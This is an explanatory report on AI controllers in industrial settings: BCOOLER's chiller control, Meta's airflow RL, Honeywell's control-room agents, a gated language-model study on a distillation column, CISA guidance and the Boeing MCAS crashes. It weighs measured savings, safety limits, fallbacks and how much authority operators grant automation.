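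Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements that engineers selected from 176. It then chooses values for 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller, the flow of the condenser water and the number of pumps to run. Engineers wrote rules by hand for one of these settings, the number of chillers to run, because a chiller should not start or stop more than once every two hours and the effects of the choice therefore last well beyond the 15 minutes that BCOOLER's networks predict.

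The program first generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every fixed limit on the settings. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away. For each combination, ten neural networks then predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value in that period of each measurement that has a limit. The networks have the same design, but each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so the standard deviation of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

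For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, BCOOLER keeps a combination $a$ only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the networks' mean prediction for that measurement, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the safety margin. From the combinations that remain, it normally picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, the same calculation for energy. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

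Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and three combinations are left:

| Option | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak water temperature (°F) | Temperature plus margin (°F) | Power plus margin (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 510 |
| B | 470 ± 40 | 44.2 ± 1.5 | 45.7 | 510 |
| C | 480 ± 15 | 44.1 ± 0.4 | 44.5 | 495 |

Option B has the lowest predicted power use, and its predicted temperature is below the limit. But the networks' temperature predictions for B differ, and the margin added for this raises the figure to 45.7°F, which is over the limit, so BCOOLER discards B. It chooses C over A because 495 is less than 510. BCOOLER would have chosen C over B even without the temperature limit, because the networks' predictions of B's power use also differ.

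The result depends on $\alpha$. If it were below 0.4, B would pass the filter and be chosen. At 3, the margin would push all three options over the limit, so BCOOLER would have nothing to choose from and the plant would return to its old rules. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with the standard deviations in the table, B would exceed 45°F about 30% of the time and C about 1%. That assumption may not hold, because ten networks that learn from the same data can agree with one another and all be wrong.

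In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, BCOOLER favours options whose power use is uncertain but might be low, instead of counting that uncertainty against them as it usually does. It still applies the temperature filter. These experiments produce the varied data needed to train the networks, and the program retrains each day on everything collected so far.

### Networks that ignored the controls

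The engineers' first serious problem was getting useful data. They had less than a year of records from operation under the old rules, which determined many of the settings in the same way throughout. The first networks predicted energy use well from the weather and the load without using the settings, so their predictions could not help a controller choose settings.

Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault, so Luo and colleagues asked cooling experts what should happen when a setting changes. For example, at a load of 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of cooling), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. The engineers checked a few dozen such relationships against the plant's records and tested whether each new version of the networks reproduced them. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version, even when ordinary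 accuracy got worse. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a related problem in the wider field, where researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy saved.

They also stopped training on data from the old rules, although they had about ten times as much of it as data from BCOOLER. Another Google team, working on a server floor, had already got better results without data from the existing controllers. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) trained one model on a week of records from the existing PID controllers and another on three hours of data recorded while they moved the fans and valves at random within safe ranges. The second model had only 1/56 as much data, but the controller that used it held temperatures closer to target and cost about 7% less to run under comparable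 conditions.

A cooling plant that runs steadily produces records with little variation, which limits what operators can learn from them before letting an AI controller change any settings. The controller has to try different settings to find out what else would work.

### Three months at two sites

Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the Sequence of Operations by running the plant with each on alternate days for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The plant used 9% less energy under BCOOLER at one site and 13% less at the other.

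This is a much stronger test than a comparison with past performance, since both controllers ran with nearly the same weather, buildings and equipment. The baseline was also better than usual because the engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the plants for AI. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has few options. A building in a hot climate might therefore save less over a year. The savings grew during the experiment, but the weather was cooling and the engineers were fixing software, so the growth does not prove that BCOOLER improved with practice.

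BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the condenser water colder in some situations than the old rules did. This increased the cooling towers' power use but reduced the chillers' power use by more. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators of Google's data centre controller, described how that system had similarly used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal.

BCOOLER stayed within the 24 limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Both sometimes broke the limits, partly because people had set some too tightly for either controller to meet.

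BCOOLER also learned to compensate for sensor drift. At times the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned this difference from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. An operator who saw only the chiller's setpoint could easily take this for a mistake. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F would start to deliver water at 47°F, and BCOOLER would have to relearn the relationship from new data. Luo and colleagues saw sensor readings jump after a recalibration, and cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger changes the chiller's behaviour just as suddenly.

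### Writing down 83 limits

Before the tests, the engineers had to turn the building managers' knowledge into rules that a program could apply. The result was 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the measurements. BCOOLER can guarantee that it meets the limits on settings, because it never generates a combination of settings that breaks one. It can only predict whether the measurements will stay within their limits, because the weather and the building's occupants also affect measurements such as water temperature.

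The managers could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it much harder to list in advance everything that could be wrong, which nobody had asked them to do before. Some of the limits were complicated. One allowed a water temperature to vary with another measurement, between bounds that a manager could change, and then applied a separate cap. The engineers also considered replacing the limits on measurements with penalties, so that BCOOLER could accept a slight violation in return for a large saving, but they struggled to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be.

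Limits that were reasonable individually could conflict with each other. On several occasions no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and the engineers discovered this only when BCOOLER produced no output. They found other errors by comparing BCOOLER's actions with those of the old rules. Several times, the limits had prevented BCOOLER from taking the same action as the old rules, so Trane and the engineers relaxed them.

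These mistakes were fairly easy to find, because a limit that is too tight wastes energy or stops the controller. A missing limit is harder to notice, because the controller may run for months before entering the condition that should have been prohibited, and may do so only when it saves power. A program that searches 100,000 combinations every five minutes is more likely to reach such a condition than a fixed sequence that repeats the same few settings. The building's management system gave some protection, since it ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

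The old rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took control only after an operator turned a switch in the management system. Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind or Trane could also turn BCOOLER off if its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn the switch again by hand before AI control could resume.

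### Is Google's own controller reinforcement learning?

It is unclear whether Google's data centre cooling system used reinforcement learning, although people often cite it as proof that the method works on industrial equipment. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reported in 2018 that it did. Gamble and Gao's post does not use the term. It describes networks that predict how actions will affect future energy use and a program that picks the best action within the constraints, which fits model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model equally well. Lazic and colleagues called DeepMind's earlier work "a predictive model of PUE".

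Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts BCOOLER as a confirmed case of RL in the field but excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that an RL controller runs them. The best evidence that one does comes from Luo and colleagues, who write that BCOOLER's core RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Several of them worked at DeepMind or Google and were in a position to know, but their paper does not describe the data centre algorithm.

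The two methods overlap in practice. MPC forecasts the process step by step, while BCOOLER learns from the results of its past decisions to predict the total energy use that follows a single choice. Both then search for the cheapest option within limits. Lazic and colleagues describe their controller as RL in their paper's abstract and as MPC in its title. The controller learns a simple linear model, which it uses to replan fan speeds and valve positions every 30 seconds. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits it with a 17.9% cut in cost and calls that result rigorously documented.

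The answer affects whether RL has been shown to work at this scale, but the operators on duty need the same limits, checks and fallback either way.

### Meta's airflow controller and newer trials

In 2021, Meta began a pilot in which a reinforcement learning (RL) program directly sets the airflow into a data centre. Most of Meta's data centres cool their servers with outside air. Fans push the air through, and water cools it in hot weather or humidifies it when it is dry. The previous control system calculated the airflow from a few measurements with a simple formula.

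Meta trained its program on a simulator of the building's physics, which accounts for the building's shape, materials and equipment. Starting from a real past situation, the program tries different airflows in the simulator, keeps the ones that score best, and trains its policy to reproduce them. BCOOLER had no accurate simulator and had to experiment on the plant. Using a simulator avoids the risk of such experiments and lets the program train for conditions the site has never had, but any error in the simulator carries over into the policy.

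Fan energy at the pilot site fell by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. In an ideal fan, power rises with the cube of the airflow, so a 20% cut in energy requires only about 7% less air. Meta has since been extending the program to other existing data centres and plans to use the same method to design new ones for AI. The program controls a single setpoint, which makes it much easier to supervise than one that controls twelve. An operator can plot the new airflow against what the old formula would have set, as Meta did in its account.

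The savings that companies report refer to different things:

| Source | What fell | Reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Cooling energy at one data centre | 40% | The same site with the program off |
| Gamble and Gao | Energy per unit of cooling | About 30% | The sites' past performance |
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plant energy at two sites | 9% and 13% | Tuned rules on alternate days |
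| Meta | Fan energy at one pilot site | 20% | The previous airflow control |

The most careful comparison found the smallest savings, though this could be a coincidence because the buildings and starting points also differed. Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that the double-digit savings reported are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators estimating savings at their own sites. It adds that the industry still refers to Google's 2016 result.

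Other companies are trying similar systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21% from a controller at a working data centre that learned from recorded data. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial due to begin in July 2026, in which a system predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match. In October 2026, Honeywell introduced a platform for whole buildings and campuses, with a pilot at the chip company NVIDIA. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), the platform combines live simulations with AI agents that can coordinate actions across a site's existing systems.

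### What data centre operators would allow

Most data centre owners and operators would not yet let AI control their equipment. For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked them which decisions they would let AI make, assuming it was adequately trained on historical data. Of the 613 who answered, 31% would let it control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints, down from 35% in 2025. For configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment, the share was 16%, up from 14%, but 71% would let AI analyse sensor data and alarms.

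The changes since 2025 are too small to be strong evidence of a trend. Even if both surveys had drawn random samples, a gap of four points would appear by chance more than one time in ten. The evidence that trust is low is stronger than the evidence that it has declined. Uptime analyst Jacquie Davis said that many operators are "nowhere near the point of handing over a lot of control tasks", as Dubie reported in *Most corporate IT is off premises* (2026).

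The survey did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many respondents had consumer chatbots in mind. A person who would never let a chatbot control a chiller might accept a program that can only choose a water temperature between 40 and 52°F. The condition in the question also offers less assurance than it seems to, since BCOOLER's networks had plenty of historical data and learned from it to ignore the controls.

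The cost of outages gives operators another reason for caution. In the same survey, 71% of those who had suffered a significant outage put the cost of their worst one at $100,000 or more, although only 77 people answered that question. If a site spends $1 million a year on power for cooling, a 10% saving is worth $100,000 a year, and one extra $500,000 outage every five years would cancel it. To accept the controller, the site's managers need good evidence that it will not cause such an outage, and a three-month trial cannot provide that.

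There is little evidence from other sites. Donnellan and colleagues report that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and that those that do are reluctant to share results for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Google and Meta wrote their controllers for buildings they own and know in detail. An operator who buys a controller from a supplier would still have to do the work that DeepMind, Trane and the building managers did, starting with the list of limits. More than half of the survey's respondents already have trouble finding qualified staff.

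## AI agents that handle abnormal situations in plant control rooms

At Yokkaichi, a program sets two valves, and the operators deal with anything unusual. Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, has developed AI agents to take over part of that work. The agents monitor a plant for early signs of trouble, identify the cause and can sometimes correct it without waiting for the operator.

Handling an abnormal situation requires a diagnosis, which controlling a loop does not. The level controller on a leaking tank closes the outlet valve just as it would for any other shortage of water, but an operator who notices the valve closing has to decide what is wrong. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong action, however skilfully it is carried out. A leak requires shutting the inlet and sending someone to look. A faulty position sensor on the valve needs a repair but no change to the process,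 and a real drop in inflow needs a check upstream.

Diagnosis is also harder to test. Engineers can score a level controller every few seconds by comparing the level with its setpoint. They can score an agent's diagnoses only when something goes wrong, so even a long trial may produce few cases.

### The trials at Ruwais

Borouge makes plastics at a large complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In June 2025, Borouge (2025) announced a proof of concept with Honeywell that would lead to "the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room". That August, Borouge (2025) announced that it had begun a similar project at the same site with Yokogawa, the supplier at Yokkaichi. The Honeywell trials ran during 2025 on a plant in live production, and Borouge declared the proof of concept a success in January 2026. On 9 June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, which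 works within Honeywell's DCS.

Honeywell describes the product as making both recommendations and automated decisions. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, by Russ Ford of Honeywell (2026), gives the clearest account of its authority at Ruwais. Ford writes that an agent there identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight", and he calls this closed-loop operation. The companies' accounts do not specify which corrections the agent could make alone, how many abnormal situations it met or how many it got wrong. They also leave unclear whether operators could veto an action before it took effect, as they can at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale but not at level 7.

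The widely repeated figures from Ruwais are projections. Borouge wrote in January that the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%, but did not define efficiency or give a baseline. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* left out the word "potential", which made the figures look like trial results. In its June launch announcement, Honeywell mentioned only a potential for a "significant increase in plant efficiency", without a number. Borouge also cites $575 million in value for 2025, which was the target for its entire AI and digital programme. That programme had more than 200 projects in 2024 and generated $573 million that year, before the Honeywell trials began.

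Honeywell planned to put Experion Cognition on sale in the third quarter of 2026. In late August, Ford still called the work at Ruwais a pilot. Borouge said it would next demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it. None of these accounts describes a plant that uses the agents routinely, the way Yokkaichi uses its controller. dpa-AFX's *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026) reports that Honeywell has also launched another industrial AI platform, but a launch is not evidence that plants have adopted it.

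### Ten minutes' warning and a wider job

Warning time is the only performance figure that Honeywell presents as measured. In several pilots, the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. Ford adds that at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a component called Operations Assistant gave up to 10 minutes' notice. It works in advisory mode, summarising the situation and guiding the operator through a response.

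A warning ten minutes before an alarm gives operators time to check a reading, call a colleague in the plant and make a correction. But the value of the warnings also depends on how many are false, and Honeywell did not give that figure in its announcement. Suppose a plant has 10 alarm incidents a day and the software checks for trouble once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. If it wrongly predicts trouble in 1% of those checks, it produces about 14 false warnings a day. Even if it catches every real incident, more than half of its warnings will be false, and operators may stop reading them.

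AI can also reduce false alarms. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said that 90 to 95% of the alarms from the security system at NVIDIA's headquarters were false (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Honeywell reports that its agents cut unnecessary alerts from the building's management system by up to 90%. Operators there can open each alarm the agents have classified and mark whether they agree. A control room that did the same would gradually build up a count of the agents' errors, which the Ruwais accounts lack.

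Honeywell expects its control-room agents to expand each operator's responsibilities. It also expects less experienced operators to run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, which matters because many veterans are retiring. In a hypothetical plant, an operator runs one unit and handles ten abnormal situations a week. Agents then resolve nine out of ten, and the company gives the operator three units. The operator now handles only the three situations a week that the agents could not resolve, one per unit. If a steam supply failure upsets all three units at once, the operator faces three emergencies with a tenth of the former practice on each unit.

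Bainbridge's argument therefore applies more strongly here than at Yokkaichi. Operators there continued to diagnose faults, and experienced operators could judge the program's advice before the program took control. A plant that hires less experienced operators because the agents supply the knowledge will have fewer people who can tell when an agent is wrong.

### A language model in charge of the targets

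Honeywell's announcements don't specify what kind of AI model its agents use. An obvious candidate is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, because it can read many kinds of information and explain its choices. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Rosenthal tested this idea in detail on a simulated distillation column, using a standard academic model in which the column separates two substances. The top product should be 99% lighter substance and the bottom product only 1%.

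Every five minutes, a conventional program puts the column's measurements into a prompt. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, returns a target for each product and a reason. Fixed rules reject impossible pairs, such as a top product less pure than the bottom one, and the model can revise its targets up to twice. The accepted targets go to a model predictive control (MPC) program, which adjusts the flows, so the language model never controls the valves directly.

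In some runs, each proposal also has to pass a safety gate:

1. The gate copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed stays as it is.
3. It compares the forecast with nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and the range of the valves.
4. If the forecast breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last accepted targets and records which limit failed and by how much.

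The cooling controller BCOOLER also uses forecasts to filter its options, but neural networks produce those forecasts. Rosenthal's gate has no learned components, so an engineer can reproduce every decision it makes exactly.

Rosenthal scored each controller by its accumulated error, which adds up how far the products are from their targets over time. An error of one percentage point for an hour scores 0.6. The main comparison covered 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition, without the gate. These are the scores at the 95th percentile, close to the worst runs:

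| Task | MPC alone | Language model above MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target from an unusual starting point | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Stay on target after the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model helped when the column started far from its target. The MPC program assumes that small changes have proportional effects, which is a poor approximation that far from the target, but the language model could choose intermediate targets. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, adding the language model made the error about ten times larger.

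The result on the first task is weaker than it looks. A score of 58.55 in runs this short means that the products were far off target, so the language model mostly did less badly than a failing controller. About 416 of the language model's 800 runs collapsed. If those runs have no score, as seems likely, the comparison leaves out many of its worst results. Rosenthal compared the language model only with a linear MPC program, and a nonlinear one might have done as well. The second result is better supported because another model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than MPC on that task, though by a factor of only about 1.7. Rosenthal did not test the strongest commercial models.

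The language model did not work well as a substitute for MPC either. When Rosenthal placed it directly above PID loops, after every change in the feed it did worse than the same loops with fixed targets. After a 20% increase, its error was 1.02, compared with 0.33 for the loops alone.

### The errors the gate could and could not stop

The language model's most serious failure built up gradually. The feed was already above normal, and a further 20% increase pushed the products off target. In six of ten runs, the model treated the column's new state as the goal and lowered its targets to match. The column then moved toward the lower targets, and the model lowered them again. In one such run, the lighter substance was heading toward 69% of the bottom product instead of the intended 1%.

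The gate let the first of these steps through because each one looked safe for the next 30 minutes. It could not foresee that the model would keep lowering its targets. Once the forecast broke a limit, the gate stopped further drift, but it held the last accepted targets, which were already wrong. No run returned to the specification within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt worked much better:

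| Version | Runs with the drift | Median error | Error at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no gate | 6 of 10 | 6.40 | 11.46 |
| Original prompt with gate | Contained after it began | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Clarified prompt, no gate | 0 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The original instruction to minimise error did not make clear that "error" meant distance from the operator's specification. An engineer can add a line clarifying this only after discovering the misunderstanding. A plant would want a gate as well as the clarification, because the gate also limits the damage from misunderstandings that nobody has found yet.

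The gate also caused problems. In 200 runs, it blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because Rosenthal had set the upper limit for top purity at 99%, the same as the target. After many feed changes, the MPC program settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above this limit, and the gate counted this as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected the operator's own specification in all 50 runs. Each run ended at its first step because there was no earlier accepted target to use instead.

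Rosenthal counts 318 of the 590 blocks as useful because they replaced a harmful proposal with the correct target. But only 56 blocks had any cause other than the purity limit, so at least 262 of the useful ones came from a limit that also blocked correct targets. In those cases the gate did not distinguish good proposals from bad ones, and it helped because the target it substituted happened to be right. Operators who saw a gate reject their own specification this often would probably want it switched off. Rosenthal mainly recommends setting targets slightly inside the safety limits, but the study did not test this.

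The gate's forecasts also ran on an exact copy of the simulated column, an advantage it could not have in a real plant. The tests changed the feed but did not break any equipment. In a real plant, an abnormal situation may involve a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, and a simulation that assumes healthy equipment will give the operator a wrong forecast when it is needed. Rosenthal recommends MPC for ordinary regulation and a gated language model only for replanning, but this combination is also untested.

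### What the security agencies advise

Rosenthal's results broadly support official advice from seven months earlier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the US and six allied countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for owners of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Its clearest restriction is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

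The advice does not rule out language models in a control room. The agencies expect companies to use them mainly in business systems, on data exported from the plant, while predictive models work closer to the equipment. A model that summarises alarms for an operator fits the advice more easily than one that decides whether a rising pressure is dangerous. The two uses are hard to keep separate in practice, though, because an operator who relies on a summary may miss whatever it leaves out.

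For AI that acts on equipment directly, the agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend:

- checking whether established technology would do the job before choosing AI;
- a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching to it;
- comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events;
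- logging the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's;
- keeping operators' manual skills in use and training them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." This responsibility extends beyond the operator on shift, as the agencies also ask owners to define the duties of AI manufacturers, equipment suppliers and the firms that install the systems. Rosenthal's study shows why those duties matter. The ambiguous prompt and the badly placed limit were both design errors, and an operator who first saw their effects as strange targets on a screen would have had little chance of tracing the cause in time.

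The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act. The agencies also warn that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. A plant owner who wants to give an agent more authority therefore has few suitable standards for certifying it.

### How much authority to give the agents

Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, argues that 50 years of added software and equipment have made plants too complex for the people who monitor them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, reports Kapur's estimate that refineries, hospitals and data centres run themselves "maybe 95%" of the time, with people handling the exceptions. If Kapur is right, leaving diagnosis to the operator is risky too, and more so as experienced staff retire. Ford wants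 companies to extend an agent's authority in steps, with explicit rules for what it may recommend and what it may do. He expects that AI may soon be able to take on more than companies will allow.

Honeywell sells these agents, so it has an interest in this argument, but the problem it describes is the one Bainbridge identified in 1983. The agents would also add to the complexity that Kapur complains about, because operators who already cannot follow the plant would have to follow the agent too. CISA and its partners warn that AI usually makes the overall system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail.

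Reliability is another obstacle. *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Venkatarayalu as saying that customers demand 99.9999% accuracy while the most advanced AI models "could be at 85%". Without a defined task, the figures are only a rough comparison, but they show how much evidence a customer would need. By the statistical standard applied to the clean record at Yokkaichi, a plant would need about 300 successes in a row to show that an agent fails less than once in 100 situations. At ten situations a week, that would take seven months. Showing 99.9999% accuracy would take three million successes, or nearly 6,000 years. No plant can therefore demonstrate that accuracy by watching an agent work, and interlocks would again have to provide most of the protection.

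Honeywell markets "autonomous control rooms", but it is more cautious about autonomy than that phrase implies. Its new platform for buildings has an autonomous mode, but Venkatarayalu said in October 2026 that the company had not opened that mode and might keep people in the loop for another two to three years. "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place," he told Lichtenberg. Kapur had said in April that the company would probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous".

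The early warnings weaken the case for letting agents act alone. If an agent can predict an alarm ten minutes ahead, an operator often has time to read its diagnosis and approve or refuse the correction. Requiring this approval would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it would keep operators in practice at judging faults. But checking every correction would also take up the attention that Honeywell hopes to free, and would make it hard for an operator to take on two more units. A company that wants each operator to run more units therefore has a reason to drop the approval step.

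## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots would intervene

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It acted without the pilots' approval, and Boeing's safety analysis relied on them to correct it if it went wrong.

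### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the air met the wing at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot could then pull into one too easily. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) of the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

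MCAS dealt with both problems by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack from one sensor on the side of the nose. The aircraft had two sensors and two computers, but only one pair controlled MCAS on any flight.
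2. If the reading was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also reset MCAS.
5. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabiliser's motors from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser. The pilots could still turn off its motor with two cutout switches between the seats and then move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel.

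### How few activations it took

Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests then showed that it needed more at low speed, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. From its neutral position, the stabiliser can move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction before it reaches a mechanical stop:

$$\frac{4.2}{0.6} = 7 \qquad\qquad \frac{4.2}{2.5} \approx 1.7$$

If nobody corrected it, MCAS would have needed seven full activations to move the stabiliser to the nose-down stop under the first limit, but only two under the second. The KNKT also gives two. The exact number depends on the stabiliser's starting position. On Lion Air 610 it was at 6.1 on the cockpit's trim scale, where each unit is one degree and zero is the nose-down stop, so a third full activation would have reached the stop.

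The 2.5-degree limit applied to each MCAS activation, not to the total. Every press of the trim switches reset MCAS and allowed it another 2.5 degrees. A pilot who pressed them too briefly could end up worse off than one who never touched them, because without a reset, MCAS would have stopped after one activation. Rosenthal's safety gate, which also checked each step separately, had a similar weakness.

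### Why Boeing rated the failure as "major"

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure is usually limited to once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

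Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines the reasoning behind that rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, hold the nose up with the column and promptly trim away the extra force. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. These assumptions followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

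Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who stopped it after three seconds would have about 0.8 degrees to undo. A full activation lasted about nine seconds.

Because the failure was rated as major, Boeing could omit some of the checks that might have shown the rating to be wrong. It did not have to trace how individual faults could cause the failure, and the KNKT believes that such an analysis would have identified the single sensor as a weakness. From one sensor failure on the young MAX fleet, the committee also roughly estimated a rate of one failure per million hours, which is rare enough for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but it shows how much depended on the major rating, which relied on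 pilots intervening.

### Simulator tests without the alarms

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. The tests did not simulate a failed sensor because, Boeing told the NTSB, it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause.

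The cause greatly affected what pilots would experience. A false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, a motor that noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The reading also distorts the airspeed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit, which triggers further alerts. Pilots in the simulator had to diagnose only the moving stabiliser, but on a real flight it would come after several other warnings, most of which pointed to a different checklist.

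Investigators disagree on whether Boeing tested the larger limit. The KNKT writes that the simulator tests covered only 0.6 degrees, while the NTSB says in a footnote that pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator after Boeing revised MCAS in 2016. Neither account describes a test of repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each activation.

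The pilots who would have to respond did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, the month it decided to revise MCAS, Boeing proposed leaving the function out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it and that existing procedures covered its failure.

An alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed also did not work on most of the aircraft. Because of a software error, it appeared only if the airline had bought an optional display, which about 20% had. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

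### The flight before, and Lion Air 610

The evening before it crashed as Lion Air 610, the aircraft had the same failure but landed safely. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as soon as the aircraft left the ground, and MCAS began pushing the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The captain knew about the replaced sensor, and an off-duty pilot in the spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He briefly turned it back on, but the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew then flew to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

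The next crew had no third pilot to help. They took off at 06:20 local time, and the stick shaker started at once. The captain soon asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not carry them out. He also took more than three and a half minutes to start reading the right checklist. Meanwhile, the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the trim switches until the movement had ended.

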